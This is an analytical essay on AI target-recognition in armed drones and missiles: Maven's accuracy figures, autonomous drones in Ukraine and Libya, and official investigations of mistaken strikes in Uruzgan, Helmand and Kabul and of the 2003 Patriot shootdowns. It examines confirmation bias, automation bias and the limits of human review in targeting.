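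Baykar is more open about autonomous flight. In December 2025, two Kizilelmas took off and flew a patrol without commands from a pilot, according to Calibre Defence's *Kizilelma*. The company expects fleets of them to patrol and intercept autonomously in future, but it is unclear whether "intercept" includes shooting. Turkey is also working on closer human direction. Jennings reports in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* that a crewed jet took control of a Kizilelma in May 2026.

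Like the Reaper, the Akinci is a propeller aircraft that can stay in the air for about a day. It has fired the Kemankeş 1, a small cruise missile that does some of the target recognition itself. Baykar's *Kemankeş 1 Fired from Bayraktar Akinci Scores Direct Hits on Airborne Targets* describes a missile with a range of more than 100 km, a flight time of about an hour and a camera-based seeker that uses AI to recognise the target. If the missile looks for its target an hour after the operator approves the launch, a pickup driving at 60 km/h could be 60 km away, with a similar truck in its place.

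An analyst at the Hudson Institute expected that the first versions of this missile would not search for and attack targets entirely without people. Baykar also advertises a new version of its older TB2 with three AI computers on board. The company claims in *Powered by Artificial Intelligence and a Turbo Engine* that this aircraft can analyse targets to detect and identify them, but this is a sales description, not a trial result.

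Much less evidence is available about China. Its manufacturers have sold armed Wing Loong and CH-series aircraft abroad for more than a decade. In November 2025, the Chinese air force released footage of the GJ-11, an uncrewed stealth jet, flying beside crewed fighters. The footage shows that the aircraft can fly in formation, but not how its software finds targets or who approves an attack. In the UN talks, China has defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. This suggests which weapons the government wants to keep legal, but they may differ from what it has built.

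### How accurate Project Maven's software is

The most detailed public figures on recognition software in service concern Project Maven, and most of them are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a result from the project's first combat trials, which began in late 2017. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, compares how the project's models performed in two countries. Manson also reported for Bloomberg in 2024 on how well the software and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps recognised tanks.

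| Conditions | Software | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials: people, vehicles and buildings | About 80% | Not given |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Not given |
| Philippines | 30% | Not given |
| Tanks, figures reported in 2024 | About 60% | 84% |
| Tanks in snow, figures reported in 2024 | Below 30% | Not given |

These figures can't show a trend, because the objects, places and definitions of success differ, but they do show that performance can drop sharply when the surroundings change. In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground of Afghanistan. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The corps' commander called the war there "our laboratory", according to the Kyiv Independent. Only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms were selected for use in Ukraine.

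The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a good argument for the Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon needs a new review when it moves to a substantially different environment. But a commander could move an approval-mode aircraft from desert to jungle without that review, and the operator might notice only that the alerts had got worse.

None of these percentages, including the soldiers' 84 percent, comes with a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many alerts would be wrong. Still, if soldiers are that much better than the software at recognising tanks, they should often overrule it, and a unit that rarely does so is probably not checking enough.

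Newer official statements describe goals and procedures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2022, aims to "meet or exceed" human performance, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2025 that, under a new programme with formal evaluation criteria, the agency had accredited two image-analysis models, including one from Maven, which had by then been in use for more than seven years.

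Shelby Pierson, a former head of analysis at the agency, considers the technology mature and wants the government to adopt it faster. But Pierson (2026) also warns in *Sensing the Threat* that targeting is more demanding than ordinary analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone planning an attack may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Models trained on fixed sets of pictures go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment, and slow approval procedures delay replacement models.

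Pierson, an advocate of the technology, also acknowledges that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores. An operator who sees a score of 0.9 on an alert may therefore have no official guidance on what to do with it.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use recognition software, but mainly on small drones that fly for minutes and destroy themselves on impact. The TB2, a long-endurance armed aircraft, was prominent in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion but carried out far fewer strikes once Russia had organised its air defences. According to CSIS, drones of all kinds were carrying out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides by 2026.

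A strike with one small drone typically involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software often takes over near the end because jamming can cut the link as the drone approaches its target.

Software can guide a drone in two ways after its link to the pilot fails. In the simpler version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link is working, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that vehicle if the link fails. The pilot has made the engagement decision but can no longer change it. In the more autonomous version, the drone compares what it sees with a library of permitted targets and can choose one after the link fails.

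In Schneider's interview, Michael Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack when jamming begins in the last kilometre, and said they may carry a target library. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. That is a short time without supervision if the pilot has already chosen the target, but a drone that chooses its own target could pick the wrong vehicle in that time.

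Accounts differ on how common the more autonomous version has become. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones were increasingly able to choose their own targets in Ukraine when jamming prevented direct control. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to attack by itself, and names Russia's V2U as the closest. But it later says in the same paper that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems", so it uses the term loosely. EurAsian Times describes another Russian drone, the Ovod, that uses machine vision to locate its target, but finding an object in an image is only part of choosing what to attack.

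These drones are good evidence that target recognition can work on a small, cheap computer in combat, but poor evidence about long-endurance patrols. Near the front line, a large share of the vehicles are military, much larger than on a farm road. A small drone that has lost its link also has to attack or crash within minutes, whereas a Reaper can circle until the link returns. A commander can therefore accept autonomous final guidance on the small drone and still refuse it on the Reaper.

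### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The report covered fighting a year earlier, in which the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself in the attack. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

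The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although some newspapers took its report to describe the first time a machine had killed someone without human direction. The panel's sentence about hunting covers both ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not what mode it was in when it attacked.

The head of STM, which makes the drone, said later in 2021 that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying the story, and it had previously advertised the drone's autonomous features. Recorded commands or data from the drone's memory might settle the question, but without them an autonomous attack in Libya remains possible but unproven.

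### The Iran war of 2026

US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The US government later put the total at 11,000, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked at the same time and planners had probably studied many of the sites for months.

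The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how an attack through Maven is meant to work. Software marks a possible target with a yellow box on live satellite or drone video. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, time and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Analysts are still responsible for confirming the software's labels. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous or judgement worse, but its supporting evidence is mainly about speed and staffing.

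Maven now also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold increase from image recognition. According to news reports, the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven during the war.

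A pattern of behaviour is harder for an operator to check than a single image. The operator can look inside a yellow box and see a truck, but to check a claim that the truck has behaved like a missile transporter for three weeks, they would have to review the detections behind that claim. If a third of those detections were wrong, the pattern might be wrong too.

Much less is public about the armed drones themselves. The United States lost dozens of Reapers in Iran, so it clearly flew many there, and their video may well have gone into Maven. But these accounts describe the targeting system as a whole. They don't trace an attack from a drone's camera to the person who approved it, or say how many targets were first flagged by software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) treat even which decisions the military is automating as largely hidden from the public.

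### Whether recognition software spares civilians

Supporters of the technology argue that better identification saves lives. In Schneider's interview, Horowitz compared modern guided weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War and argued that greater accuracy generally makes civilian casualties less likely. Maven also shows commanders the positions of civilians and of their own forces. Because software is not subject to fatigue, it could detect a family at the edge of an image that an exhausted analyst had missed.

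The historical comparison is sound, but it mainly concerns how accurately weapons hit the targets their users choose. Recognition software affects which targets they choose, and a missile accurate to within a metre can still kill farm workers if the software misidentifies their truck.

Critics worry that armed forces will use the time they save to attack more often. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Pentagon officials presented Maven as an intelligence tool, although its purpose from the beginning was to speed up finding and attacking targets. Manson's interviewer at Tech Policy Press asked what happens when the friction around lethal force disappears. Some of that friction is wasted work, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another, but the time it took also gave people a chance to reconsider an attack.

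Both sides can be right, because the number of wrongful attacks can rise while the error rate falls. If a force makes 100 attacks a month and 10 percent hit the wrong target, it makes 10 wrongful attacks. If new software halves the error rate but the force then makes 1,000 attacks a month, it makes 50. The error rate would have to fall to 1 percent to keep the number at 10.

Supporters can argue that the extra attacks may replace artillery fire that would have killed more civilians, or may end the war sooner. That is plausible when the software finds tanks and launchers in open country, though it depends on what the force would otherwise have done. There is very little published evidence that software improves the identification of people in pickup trucks, although there is strong evidence that it speeds up targeting.

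Governments often respond to such worries by pointing out that a human approved each attack, but this doesn't show how long that person spent reviewing the target. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published a rare account of such reviews in Gaza, quoting Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that used surveillance data to mark people as suspected militants. The officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

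Lavender used data about people rather than aircraft video, and the accounts of anonymous officers cannot establish how common the practice was. If their description is accurate, a person approved every target, but the check could catch a mistake only if the person selected was a woman.

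## Investigations of strikes and shootdowns that went wrong

Official investigators can learn much more about an attack than journalists who rely on anonymous officers, because they can question people under oath, read the messages a crew sent and replay the video. They have investigated three mistaken American strikes that involved drones and the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003.

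In the three drone cases, people judged what they saw without recognition software. The cases are therefore poor evidence about automation bias but good evidence about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief and interpret new evidence in its favour. None of the investigators tested whether alerting software would have changed the outcome, so any answer is inference.

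### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces landed with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted radio messages calling insurgents together for an attack, and an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village from the north. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group persecuted by the Taliban. According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

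The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34, and a Predator crew in Nevada took over the watch. The crew reported by radio to a controller in Khod, who was with the commander deciding whether to attack. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages, but had no direct contact with the controller.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, uses the official record to trace how the crew handled the analysts' reports of children. Two minutes after the gunship left, the analysts reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and soon afterwards two. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the controller about two "possible" children. A few minutes later the crew saw what looked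 like a scuffle and reported, without asking the analysts, that the passengers might be using human shields.

About two hours later, the controller asked whether "children" meant toddlers or teenagers. The crew estimated early teens, the analysts revised their count to one adolescent, and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the time the helicopter crews received their orders, the description no longer mentioned children. According to a book quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), those crews were told of 21 men of military age and at least three weapons.

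There was also disagreement about why the vehicles changed direction. Two American jets flew over shortly before 7:00, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were avoiding contact or trying to get round the side of the American position ("flanking"). The analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking anyone. The crew never passed this assessment to the controller. The pilot later defended the flanking interpretation as the "conservative" one because it protected the troops on the ground, but one of the investigators had understood a conservative call to mean not firing.

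Meanwhile, the helicopter crews were told that troops were already in contact with the enemy, although the commander had asked for aircraft only in case fighting broke out. The crews took off expecting trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban fighters closing in.

Officers at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar came close to preventing the attack. Their military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video. The vehicles were almost 13 kilometres from Khod by then and moving away. The staff agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, ideally without firing. The commander in Khod did not know about this plan. He had heard that a second enemy group was approaching from the south and believed his force was about to be surrounded.

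At 8:46, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles on his order. The crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders named 23. The passengers had no weapons, although both the Predator crew and the analysts had reported rifles.

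Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse what the crew sent. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) states that four officers received reprimands and two junior officers milder admonishments. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

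Holder thinks the investigators missed the main problem. In his reading of the transcripts, the crew had already decided that a strike was desirable and were looking for what the rules required: weapons, adult men and threatening movement. Nobody seriously asked whether the passengers might be civilians, and the investigators treated this as normal. He accepts that one case can't show how common the practice is. The commander also had reasons for alarm that did not come from the Predator, including the intercepted messages and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages. Those reasons made an attack on Khod more likely, but they didn't show that these vehicles would take part in it.

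Software could have helped by sending a plain count of children directly to the commander and keeping the earlier counts visible. A running display of the vehicles' distance to Khod might also have helped. Colonel Gus Benton, who was in charge at a higher headquarters, pressed for a strike because he had missed a small direction indicator in the corner of the video and believed the vehicles were getting closer.

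A software alert for "rifle" would probably have made matters worse. The analysts were right about the children and the route but wrong about the weapons, and software working from the same images could easily have produced the same error. The crew would then have had three apparent confirmations of rifles that did not exist.

### Helmand, April 2011

On the morning of 6 April 2011, insurgents ambushed US Marines on a heavily mined road in Helmand province. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* uses a 381-page military report and interviews to reconstruct what followed. The Marines reported gunfire at 8:20, and a Predator was overhead within seven minutes.

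At 8:41, the pilot in Nevada saw three figures lying in a poppy field. He warned that they might be animals. When the heat of gunfire appeared as white flashes beside them, he concluded that they were the enemy. Thirty-one seconds after he reported the flashes, Marines at a base 12 miles from the fight told the crew to prepare a strike if the shooters could be confirmed as hostile. They authorised the strike at 8:49. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and a Navy medic, Benjamin Rast.

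An Air Force analyst in Indiana had looked at the same flashes and typed that the three were friendly and shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. The analyst quickly withdrew the word "friendlies" and wrote that it was impossible to tell who they were, but remained certain about the direction of fire. The message went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California. They thought the shots were going east and asked the analyst to check again. The trainee did not tell the crew about the doubt. The analyst could not hear the radio and did not know that a strike was close.

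The Marines on the ground also gave wrong information. Their lieutenant, Christopher Huff, reported that all his men were within 50 yards of the road, when some were more than 200 yards away. The officers at the base told him the Predator was ready to strike near a low structure marked "Building 58" on their maps. A corporal with the squad found that building on the map only seconds before impact. It was behind the squad, not where they thought the insurgents were.

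Colonel Randy Newman, the Marine officer who led the investigation, placed much of the blame on Huff but concluded that nobody had been culpably negligent. He thought the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. The analysts replied that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger unless they saw women, children or a possible war crime. The Marine battalion in charge had also recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying Predator strikes.

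That change had a purpose, since troops under fire can die while people in three American states discuss a video, and a rule that lets any analyst halt a strike will sometimes lead to deaths. But Huff told investigators that the insurgents' fire had mostly died down before the missile arrived. Eight minutes was also long enough to get the pilot a one-line message about the direction of fire. PBS's *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* describes these as the first known friendly-fire deaths from an unmanned aircraft, and reports that neither the Marine officers nor the crew knew about the analysts' doubts.

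When the pilot watched the recording, he saw that the flashes pointed away from the road. He could not explain how he had seen them pointing toward it during the mission. His mistake was much like the false memories of the airline pilots in the simulator.

An alert marking "three shooters" would have added nothing, since everyone had seen them. If it had marked "three hostile shooters", it might have settled the argument in California sooner, but wrongly. A map that automatically showed each Marine's position would have been far more useful, as would a control station that warned the crew that a disagreement about the target was unresolved. Either tool could fail, and a broken position transmitter could keep the crew from recognizing a friendly soldier.

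### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation from Afghanistan. American officers expected another attack, and several intelligence reports said it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, as many as six Reapers were watching a compound linked to the regional branch of Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped there.

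The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid organisation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, later gave reporters a timeline of the day (transcript in U.S. Central Command, 2021).

| Time | What the military observed | What it was, or how the military interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and collects a man's bag | The compound was a suspected Islamic State site |
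| 9:35 | Three men enter another building | It included the aid organisation's office |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs | About this time, intelligence said that an Islamic State leader was dropping off supplies |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot | The military thought the load was explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport | The military saw the man who approached it as a co-conspirator |
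| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car | The strike killed ten civilians |

The military later found that the load was probably water canisters, the NZ Herald reports. Seven of the dead were children. The youngest was two years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*.

Central Command finished its own investigation within a week and a half but did not release it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Analysts inferred that a package contained explosives partly because Ahmadi handled it carefully. They took his errands around the city as an attempt to avoid surveillance, and one official treated a man who shut the courtyard gate as part of the plot. These observations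 were accurate, but they were equally consistent with an aid worker's day.

The intelligence had some basis. The next day, insurgents fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. But Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so a description of one fits the cars of thousands of harmless drivers. Recognition software might have correctly labelled Ahmadi's car "white Toyota Corolla" with very high confidence, and that label might have made the team even surer that they had the right car.

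Some kinds of alert could have helped. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before launch. He told reporters that the evidence was easy to miss unless one was looking for it. Software that looked only for children would not have been influenced by the team's expectations. According to Khan, a CIA drone outside military control also observed children moments before impact. An automatic link between the two video feeds might have shown the strike team that sighting, though possibly too late even to divert the missile.

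Several targeting experts hope that software could also compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, NDTV reports. If the aid organisation's office was on the map, such a check might have identified it that morning. Someone would still have had to treat the result as a reason for doubt, and a team that already believed in the plot could instead have concluded that the attackers were using the office as cover.

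### The finding that nobody broke the law in Kabul

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of the classified full report, attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said found no violation of the law of war. He told reporters that the fault lay in an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

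Critics found this account inadequate. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International said that admitting mistakes was not enough and pointed to long-standing problems in how the US military analyses intelligence (Amnesty International USA, *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike*, 2021). The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Hina Shamsi of the ACLU, which represented the aid organisation, said the released pages showed that the personnel had seen what they wanted to see.

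The finding could be right, because an honest mistake can be lawful, but the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. McKenzie's own briefing gives mixed evidence on whether they did. He stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had followed the car for eight hours, but then said that the team had not had enough time to study the driver's pattern of life. One witness also told the Central Command investigators that new intelligence, received before the strike, indicated that the expected attack had been delayed until the next day. The team went ahead partly because it feared losing the car.

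If that witness was right, the crew may have had time to find out more about the house and who lived there. The risk of losing track of a car bomb near a crowded airport would still have counted heavily. Said's classified report may address this, but the published summary does not, so outsiders can't tell whether the precautions were good enough.

The criticism of what officials told the public is better supported. Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials and members of the strike team knew that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead. Central Command said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and three days after the attack the most senior American officer called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published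 evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Software identified the target in the Patriot cases. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado, which was descending towards its airfield, as a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

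The board found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad because engineers had based them on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and paid little attention to false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

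The battery's crew had a much better excuse for trusting the label than most drone operators would have. The missile appeared to be aimed at them, so waiting would have been dangerous if it had been real, whereas a Reaper crew watching a car from another continent faces no such danger.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was operating automatically, so it launched as soon as they were ready. In a veto mode, an order meant only as preparation can become an attack. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar, believing that an enemy radar had locked on to the F-16. No one was injured.

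The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Friendly flights therefore outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alerts alongside nine real ones. The board found that operators had been trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control, better displays and better training.

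The Patriots intercepted all nine missiles, so trusting the software also saved lives. A crew that stopped to question every alert might have let a missile through. Crews need to know which kinds of alert are likely to be false, so that they can question those. The Patriot software was far more reliable at identifying real ballistic missiles than at recognizing friendly aircraft that resembled them.

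### Why hours of watching did not prevent mistakes

The four cases differ enormously in how long people had to look.

| Case | Time available | Evidence against an attack | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | More than three hours | Children, and vehicles driving away | The Predator crew played it down or did not pass it on |
| Helmand | Eight minutes after the muzzle flashes | Shots aimed away from the Marines | It stayed in a chat between analysts and a coordinator |
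| Kabul | Eight hours | Ordinary errands, and children at the house | The team saw the errands as preparation and missed the children |
| Tornado | About a minute | A flight path that would soon have changed | The crew fired before the software could correct itself |

Extra time would probably have saved the Tornado and might have saved the two men in Helmand. It did little good in Uruzgan or Kabul, because the watchers took almost anything they saw as further evidence of a threat. The Uruzgan crew assumed that passengers who showed no weapons were hiding them, and took stopping to pray as a sign that the passengers were Taliban. The controller later told investigators that the convoy could have avoided the attack if it had "travelled north".

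Long endurance therefore helps only if somebody can say in advance what would count as evidence of innocence. When the first alert arrives, a crew could write down which observations would make them drop the target. If they can't think of any, another hour of video is unlikely to change their minds. Nobody tried this in any of the four cases, so its value is a guess, but it would be easy to test with recorded patrols.

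Separate reviewers did better than the crews in two cases. The Florida analysts doubted the flanking story, and the Indiana analyst noticed the direction of the shots, although they were watching the same video as the pilots. They had less contact with the troops in danger, which may have made it easier to see other explanations. The experiments on paired crews suggested that a second person does not help if both trust the same computer. In these two cases the reviewers raised useful doubts, but the organisation failed to pass them on to the person deciding.

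A strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 went wrong in a similar way. The US military announced that it had killed five terrorists, but the dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. 1619 Education, summarising the released investigation, reports that the analysts disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle and felt pressure to strike quickly. Afterwards, the command told its staff that they must tell the commander about discrepancies at any stage of a strike and that anyone could speak up, according to the investigation file released by the US military (2018). The rule is sensible, but an analyst who doesn't know that a strike is imminent, like the one in Indiana, cannot use it in time.

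These cases suggest that software that carries doubts to the decision-maker could be more useful than software that finds targets. In Uruzgan and Helmand, people had already noticed the crucial contradiction. A system that sent it to the commander and required an answer before enabling the weapon would have addressed the failure. It would also have delayed strikes that troops urgently needed. If analysts raised too many weak objections, operators would soon dismiss them as they dismiss false alarms.

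In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former platoon leader of US Army Rangers recalls authorising fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009 and wounding two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks that AI which combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting it make the decision. However, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same mistaken conclusion. A program given only those reports might have found no contradiction to flag and assigned that conclusion even greater confidence.

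In August 2022, the Pentagon announced a plan to reduce confirmation bias and misidentification. The plan included training and special cells to assess civilian harm. The 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting manual also adds material on limiting harm to civilians. These measures address a cause of the Kabul strike, but only records of later decisions could show whether they work.

### Attacks that people refused or called off

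The investigation files contain several decisions to hold fire. In Uruzgan, the AC-130 gunship did not attack because nobody could positively identify the vehicles as hostile. Its commander later told investigators that he had not considered them an obvious direct threat. Gregory finds little sign of such reluctance in the radio transcript, which suggests that the crew wanted permission to fire. But the ground commander kept waiting, at least for the first few hours.

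Cowan advised against a strike because of the evidence. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw the coloured clothing, though by then it was too late for many of the passengers. Veteran crews also describe aborted attacks, such as the missiles steered away after release in Thompson's account. These examples show that people can refuse or stop an attack, but not how often they do so or how often they are right.

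Refused attacks seldom lead to investigations, mainly because they leave nobody dead. The refusals in Uruzgan became public only because the attack went ahead anyway. The published record therefore doesn't show whether crews correctly refused 1,000 attacks or two for every mistaken one they approved. The four failures would look like rare lapses in a strong system of human control at the first ratio, but would suggest weak control at the second.

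Armed forces already keep video, chat messages and radio recordings, so they could review a random sample of missions on which a crew considered an attack. Reviewers who did not know the outcome would judge each decision. They would often be unable to establish who was in a vehicle the crew chose not to attack, so some of those decisions could not be scored. The sample would still show how often crews asked for another look and whether commanders listened when somebody objected.

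### What military investigators leave out

Investigators can examine only the mistakes they hear about. In an interview with NPR (2022), Azmat Khan described families whose relatives' deaths in airstrikes had never been reported to the government. The dead had no death certificates and did not appear in United Nations figures, and Khan confirmed many of the deaths from gravestones. A mistaken attack on a remote farm road would be much easier to miss than the Kabul strike, because that strike happened in a capital full of journalists and its victim worked for an American employer.

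The armed force that made the attack usually leads the investigation. American officers investigated Uruzgan, Helmand and Kabul, and Central Command initially investigated its own strike. Insiders can see classified video and understand the procedures, and they can be scathing about officers on their own side, as McHale was. But they may accept as normal practices that an outsider would question, which is Holder's complaint about Uruzgan. The Tornado inquiry was different because its investigators came from the country that had lost the aircraft, and they criticised the Patriot's software, training and rules of engagement in some detail.

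Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The official Uruzgan transcripts became public after a freedom-of-information request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). Holder considers them the only public record of a drone crew's conversation during a live operation. The Kabul report remains classified, and the Pentagon usually publishes only brief summaries of civilian casualties. The New York Times found that officials rarely acknowledge failings and, when they do, tend to present them as unavoidable and uncommon. Investigators who know how an attack ended may make the opposite mistake and treat a clue as obvious when it was one of hundreds on the screen.

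Investigations of newer cases have added little so far. The second review of the strike near Baghdadi's compound has not been published. The Pentagon has announced an investigation into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that strike is not known to have involved this kind of aircraft or alert.

Holder recommends releasing transcripts and video from strikes that apparently went well, not just from disasters. The armed forces could remove names and sensitive locations first. For an aircraft that sends alerts, the most useful release would include the original alert, everything the operator looked at before responding, and any objection that didn't reach the operator.
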